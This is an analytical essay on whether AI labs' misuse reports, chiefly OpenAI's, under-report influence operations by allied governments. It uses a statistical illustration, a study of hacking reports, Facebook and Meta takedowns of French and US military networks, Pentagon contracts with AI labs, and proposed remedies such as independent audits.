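BlackCore differs because Viginum's work gives OpenAI something to search for. OpenAI has used the agency's findings before, when it revised its rating of "Stop News" after Viginum helped show that the British "partnerships" behind that rating were probably fictional. It could also use Viginum's work to check its own records for BlackCore. If the firm never used OpenAI's models, there would be no case to publish. But an outsider who sees no report cannot tell whether OpenAI searched and found nothing, banned some accounts quietly or never looked.

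### Why the counts cannot prove bias

Suppose 100 influence operations use a lab's models, 80 of them from adversaries and 20 from allies. The lab detects half of the adversary operations but only a quarter of the allied ones, then publishes 60% of the adversary cases it has detected and 40% of the allied cases. Its reports would cover 24 adversary operations and 2 allied ones. These rates are invented to illustrate how moderate gaps in detection and publication combine.

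| | Adversaries | Allies | Allied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations that exist | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Operations detected | 40 | 5 | 11.1% |
| Cases published | 24 | 2 | 7.7% |

Allies carry out a fifth of the activity but make up 7.7% of the published cases. A lab that treated everyone equally would publish the same share if the world instead contained 240 adversary operations and 20 allied ones. If it detected half of all operations and published 60% of those, it would publish 72 adversary cases and six allied ones. Someone who has only the reports cannot tell the biased lab from the fair one.

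This is because the published ratio is the product of three other ratios. In the first example it is 20/80 × 25/50 × 40/60, which equals 2/24. The reports reveal only the product, and many combinations of the three ratios could produce it. OpenAI's record is close to the example, with allies accounting for two of 23 cases, or 8.7%, when mixed and unassigned cases are excluded.

The two gaps also have different causes. A lab might detect fewer allied operations because their operators use DeepSeek, or because the lab can ban users in Russia for their location alone. Both could happen without the lab wanting to protect allies. A publication gap is harder to excuse, because the lab already knows about the case and is choosing whether to publish it. In the example, the detection gap alone would cut the allied share from 20% to 11.1%, and the publication gap alone would cut it to 14.3%.

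If labs disclosed how many operations they had banned from each country, outsiders could at least tell differences in detection apart from differences in publication, but they would still need many cases. In the example, the lab published two of its five allied cases, a lower share than 24 of 40. But a lab that gave every case the same 60% chance of publication would publish two or fewer out of five about 32% of the time.

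## Arguments for and against one standard for allies and adversaries

The published counts are consistent with both fair and biased reporting, so they cannot settle how labs should treat allied operations. The answer depends on what the reports are for and who is harmed when a lab leaves an operation out.

### The case for one standard

The simplest argument for one standard is that the companies' own rules forbid deception by anyone. Government involvement could even make a violation more serious. Facebook's *December 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) promised the broadest enforcement against deception by foreign actors or on behalf of any government, with no exception for friendly governments.

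A defender of selective reporting can correctly reply that these rules decide who gets banned, and that a company may enforce them evenly while publishing only the cases it finds instructive. But readers who see such a rule at the front of a threat report will naturally assume it covers the report too.

People who are deceived also have the same interest in knowing about it, whoever deceived them. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) revealed that the US military had used fake accounts posing as Filipinos to attack Chinese masks, test kits and vaccines. Reuters identified at least 300 such accounts on X. Nina Castillo-Carandang, a former adviser to the Philippine government, asked, "Why did you do it when people were dying?" China's Sinovac was the main vaccine available in the Philippines for about a year, so a Filipino deciding whether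 to take it had good reason to want to know that the warnings came from a military base in Florida.

One counterargument is that most influence operations reach hardly anyone, and Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts or whether they led to deaths. But low reach doesn't distinguish allies from adversaries, and OpenAI reported a Russian operation that it rated 1, the lowest level on the Breakout Scale.

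A third argument is that people who run operations for hire change clients. *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026) describes a Pentagon program of foreign-language websites that Congress nominally defunded in 2014. Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet, then hired at least one contractor who had run the sites. If a lab bans a contractor but keeps the ban quiet because the current client is friendly, other companies will have no warning when the contractor starts working for someone else. Strictly, this supports only naming contractors, which a lab could do without naming their clients.

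Finally, researchers and legislators use misuse reports to judge who runs influence operations. If labs leave out allied cases, these readers will overestimate the adversaries' share without knowing by how much. The main empirical support for this worry comes from research on hacking.

### What a study of hacking reports found

For *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay collected 700 public reports on targeted hacking and surveillance from 2009 to 2018, 629 written by security companies and 71 by independent research centers. They recorded whom each operation targeted, where the targets were and which state the report blamed, and then examined three operations in detail.

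Only 82 of the 629 commercial reports (13%) discussed threats to civil society, such as activists, journalists and charities, and 22 made them the main subject. The companies blamed a state for targeting civil society 40 times, naming China 18 times, Russia 11 times and Iran six times (88% combined). The independent centers blamed the same three countries for six campaigns and other governments for 11, including those of Ethiopia, Mexico and Saudi Arabia.

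In one detailed case, five commercial reports covered the hacking group Tropic Trooper. None mentioned its attacks on Tibetan activists, although one listed a web address containing "tibetnews" among its technical evidence.

Maschmeyer and colleagues blame commercial incentives. Security companies publish reports partly to attract customers, many of them in North America, and a sophisticated attack by a famous adversary makes a better advertisement than a simple one on a charity. The researchers call these failures "of omission rather than commission". They acknowledge that independent centers have their own bias toward civil society and that the study's statistics cannot establish a cause.

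The finding applies only partly to AI labs. A security company hopes to sell protection against the attacks it describes, whereas a lab is reporting abuse of its own product, which makes poor advertising. But like security companies, labs choose their own cases and write largely for American readers, who already worry about Russia and China.

The study also contains little about allied democracies. Saudi Arabia, Bahrain, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, which appeared only in the independent reports, are American security partners but not democracies. The results on commercial spyware are closer to the STOIC case, because NSO Group, a leading vendor, is like STOIC a private Israeli company that works for clients who prefer to stay hidden. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had tracked the use of such spyware against civil society in 22 countries, but only eight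 of the 629 commercial reports covered its targeted use.

### Two Western militaries

Facebook has twice named people associated with a Western military, so it is at least possible for a company to do this.

In December 2020, Facebook removed 84 Facebook accounts, 14 Instagram accounts, six Pages and nine Groups that originated in France and mainly targeted the Central African Republic and Mali. The operators posed as locals, praised the French military and criticized Russia. They also befriended and argued with accounts from a Russian operation, and each side accused the other of being fake. Facebook's report, *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from France and Russia* (Gleicher and Agranovich, 2020), covered the French network alongside two Russian ones and linked it to "individuals associated with French military". According to AP's *Facebook removes French, Russian accounts active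 in Africa*, Facebook had not previously acted against a network tied to people associated with a Western government.

Facebook stopped short of blaming France. PTI's *Facebook takes down fake accounts for coordinated influence campaigns* (2020) quoted Gleicher as saying the company had found no evidence of "institutional" support from the military. The French defense ministry did not deny the allegation when the news site Sahelien.com asked about it for *Facebook uncovers a French military disinformation campaign targeting Mali*.

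The second case concerned Meta's own government, which is a harder test of a single standard than an ally would be. Meta's *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) described 39 Facebook accounts, 26 Instagram accounts, 16 Pages and two Groups that targeted Central Asia and the Middle East. The operators posed as locals but posted mostly during American business hours. Meta linked them to "individuals associated with the US military".

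Meta took a long time to publicly link a network of fake accounts to the U.S. military. Reuters found that Facebook had warned the Pentagon about the accounts in the summer of 2020. The military replied that many of them served counterterrorism and asked the company to leave the content up, and some of the accounts stayed active. Meta and Twitter removed the network in July and August 2022 and gave data to outside researchers. When Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Unheard Voice* (2022) on August 24, Meta had publicly named only the country of origin. It disclosed the link to the military in its November quarterly report, which also covered Chinese and Russian networks that Meta had first reported about two months earlier. The report's entry on the American network has no technical indicators, though Meta had released them for the other two.

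Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory analyzed nearly 300,000 tweets from 146 accounts, along with the material from Meta. The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, and only 19% of the covert accounts and Pages had more than 1,000 followers. The two most-followed Twitter accounts in the data openly declared their connection to the US military. But a few posts reached large audiences, including two Facebook videos with hundreds of thousands of views each.

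The report embarrassed the Pentagon, which ordered a broad review of its covert online work. DiResta, who co-wrote the report, later examined seven newer websites that appeared to be linked to the Pentagon. Their operators seem to have mostly replaced fake personas with advertisements, and posts from the sites' main X accounts gained more than 67 million views. The articles she checked from one of the sites were largely factual but slanted, and the sites disclosed US government funding without naming the military. If the review caused this change, exposure reduced one kind of deception but also pushed the operators toward a method that reaches far more people.

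Both precedents come from a social media company, which can see what fake accounts do. OpenAI did not name an allied government as a client in any of the cases counted earlier.

### The case for concentrating on adversaries

A lab can spend most of its time investigating Russia, China and Iran and still publish a case involving an allied democracy when it finds one. Most arguments for concentrating on adversaries justify spending more time on them, but not withholding a case that investigators have already proved against an ally.

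Investigators have limited time, and adversaries may run more and larger operations than allies. That is a good reason to hire more Russian speakers, but it has no bearing on whether to publish a finished case about a firm in Paris. In its 2022 report, Meta counted 1,633 Facebook accounts and about $105,000 in advertising for the Russian network, against 39 accounts and about $2,500 for the American one. The Pages of one of the Russian networks that Facebook removed in 2020 had 5.7 million followers, while the French Pages had about 4,700. But larger networks don't always have more followers. In 2022, the American network's Pages had about 22,000 followers, and the Russian network's had about 4,000.

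OpenAI's argument is about repression by regimes that, according to its June 2026 report, use AI to "coerce critics" and "surveil communities". A government that imprisons dissidents can do serious harm with a list of its critics, which justifies giving such cases priority. The argument is weaker for fake comments aimed at foreigners, whom the government usually cannot arrest. The American vaccine campaign shows that a democracy can endanger people abroad without repressing anyone.

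Evidence against allied governments is also often thinner. A company that accuses an ally on weak evidence may defame people and discredit its other reports. But it can limit its report to what it has proved, as Facebook did with the French network. Facebook has shown the same restraint toward Russia. Fortune (2021) reported that Facebook named Fazze, a firm working mainly from Russia, as the operator of a smear campaign against Western vaccines. Russia was marketing its own vaccine abroad, yet Facebook described the client as unknown and did not speculate about the motive.

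The national security argument goes further, because it could justify withholding a proven case. A senior US defense official told the Washington Post that "ceding an entire domain to an adversary would be unwise", according to AlterNet's *Pentagon demands audit of fake social media accounts used in psychological operations* (2022). If the military is using false identities to infiltrate a terrorist group, a public report could ruin the operation and endanger people, so an American company could reasonably delay publication.

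The years of private diplomacy over the vaccine campaign are much harder to defend. After Facebook's first warning, the Pentagon promised to stop spreading COVID-19 propaganda, but the campaign continued. Facebook then complained to the Biden administration, which ordered the military to stop in spring 2021, but Reuters still found deceptive posts that summer. Private pressure eventually worked, but the Filipinos targeted by the posts didn't learn who was behind them until 2024. Secrecy may not have protected the operation from rivals either. TweakTown's *US Military caught spreading propaganda by Facebook and Twitter*, drawing on the Washington Post, reports that Agranovich warned the Pentagon in 2020 that adversaries could find the accounts if Facebook could.

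A lab's loyalty to its own country also doesn't justify a general exemption for that country's allies. When a foreign firm impersonates Americans to influence Congress, as STOIC did, loyalty to the United States is a reason to report the operation.

The remaining worry is false equivalence. If a report gives a small allied operation the same space as a vast Russian one, readers may conclude that all countries do this equally. Chinese state media have an interest in encouraging that view. China Daily's *Deceptive tactics deployed to promote pro-West, anti-China narratives on social media* presented the Graphika and Stanford findings as a story about Western media influence operations.

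Applying one standard to allies and adversaries doesn't require giving every operation equal space. A company can publish the size, reach and methods of each operation so that readers can see how they differ. Leaving out allied operations carries its own risk, because operations tend to come out anyway, and propagandists can then cite a cover-up as well as the operation itself.

### Government contracts

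American labs also sell their models to the government they might have to expose. In July 2025 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI signed Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to documents described in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The contracts allow the companies to receive briefings on military missions and threats, and Google was to brief the Pentagon on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries". This exchange could skew which operations the labs detect, even if everyone acts in good faith, because the Pentagon has far more reason to pass on leads about Russia than about France or itself.

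The Pentagon has also shown that it can punish a supplier that displeases it. Anthropic wanted contractual bans on the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) quoted a senior official as being "dead serious" about cutting the company off and making the Pentagon's vendors do the same. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and banned its services from government use. The Intercept reported that a federal judge overturned the decision in August, but a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation in September. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in May that eight other companies, including OpenAI and Google, had agreed to deploy AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". The dispute was not about misuse reports, but it gives labs a reason to hesitate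 before publishing a report on a Pentagon operation.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes contract language that lets the department use its models for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI's three red lines cover mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, and none mentions influence operations. In 2019, Congress explicitly authorized the military to conduct clandestine influence operations abroad, according to Reuters. A covert campaign aimed at foreigners could therefore count as a lawful purpose.

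OpenAI may still prevent the Pentagon from using its models for covert persuasion. It keeps control of its safeguards, and it has published only part of the contract. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) found a request for models with "minimal refusal rates" in one contract document, but OpenAI says it rejected that wording and the Pentagon says no active contract contains it. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has used the models this way.

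Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who uses its products, but a clause reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* lets the company tailor its restrictions for certain government customers. ConductAtlas points out that the public cannot find out which exceptions Anthropic has granted. Anthropic has said that its ban on disinformation campaigns still applies when it allows foreign intelligence analysis.

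If a lab approved covert persuasion for a government customer, the work would not break the lab's rules, so it would not count as misuse. The lab's reports would omit the operation even if it published every violation it found and applied the same standard to allies and adversaries.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that letting companies report on the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. She was discussing product risks generally, but the point applies at least as well to a company reporting on its customers. A conflict of interest does not prove bias, however. OpenAI published both of its clear allied cases before the July 2025 contracts, and none of its 11 later cases is clearly allied. This is weak evidence of bias, because even at the earlier rate of two in 16, there would be about a 23% chance of seeing no allied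 cases among the next 11.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is for labs to publish their selection criteria. Maschmeyer and colleagues call for transparent criteria in research on digital threats. A lab could state how it weighs reach, novelty and harm, and whether it ever withholds a case at a government's request. A vague criterion such as "notable" can justify almost any choice, but very precise criteria could let operators learn how to stay just below the threshold for publication.

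Totals by country of origin, including unpublished cases, would be more useful because they would expose a gap between what a lab finds and what it publishes. They would also take more work to produce, because investigators would have to assign a country to many minor cases that they now close without one, and they would get some wrong. A total of one for a small country might also reveal an active investigation. Annual figures with a large "unknown" category would reduce both problems, though a lab could hide awkward cases in that category.

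Labs could also adopt one evidence threshold for naming clients. A rule that required an official US finding would look neutral but would mostly expose adversaries. A better rule would accept payment records, internal documents or well-sourced journalism for any country and require the lab to state how confident it is. This would create legal risk, since a lab that named clients based on journalists' evidence would sometimes be wrong.

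Corrections are easier, and Meta already makes them. Meta (2022) updated its report on a Russian network in December 2022 to name two companies behind it, and Facebook had earlier revised its follower counts for the French network. OpenAI could likewise update its pages on STOIC. Someone at the lab would have to keep following old cases, which is dull work and takes time from new investigations.

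None of these measures would let an outsider check whether a lab had withheld a proven case. Someone independent would have to read the unpublished files. An auditor bound by confidentiality could sample closed cases, compare how the lab treated similar operations from different countries, and publish only the overall result. Companies can share sensitive data with outsiders, as Meta and Twitter did when they gave Graphika and Stanford data on the American network, but those companies chose what to hand over, and an auditor would need to make that choice itself.

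Audits would be expensive and would expose users' private conversations to more people. The auditor would need to be independent of both the labs and their government customers, which rules out some of the people best qualified to do the work. An auditor without a security clearance also could not inspect what the Pentagon does with a model on a classified network.
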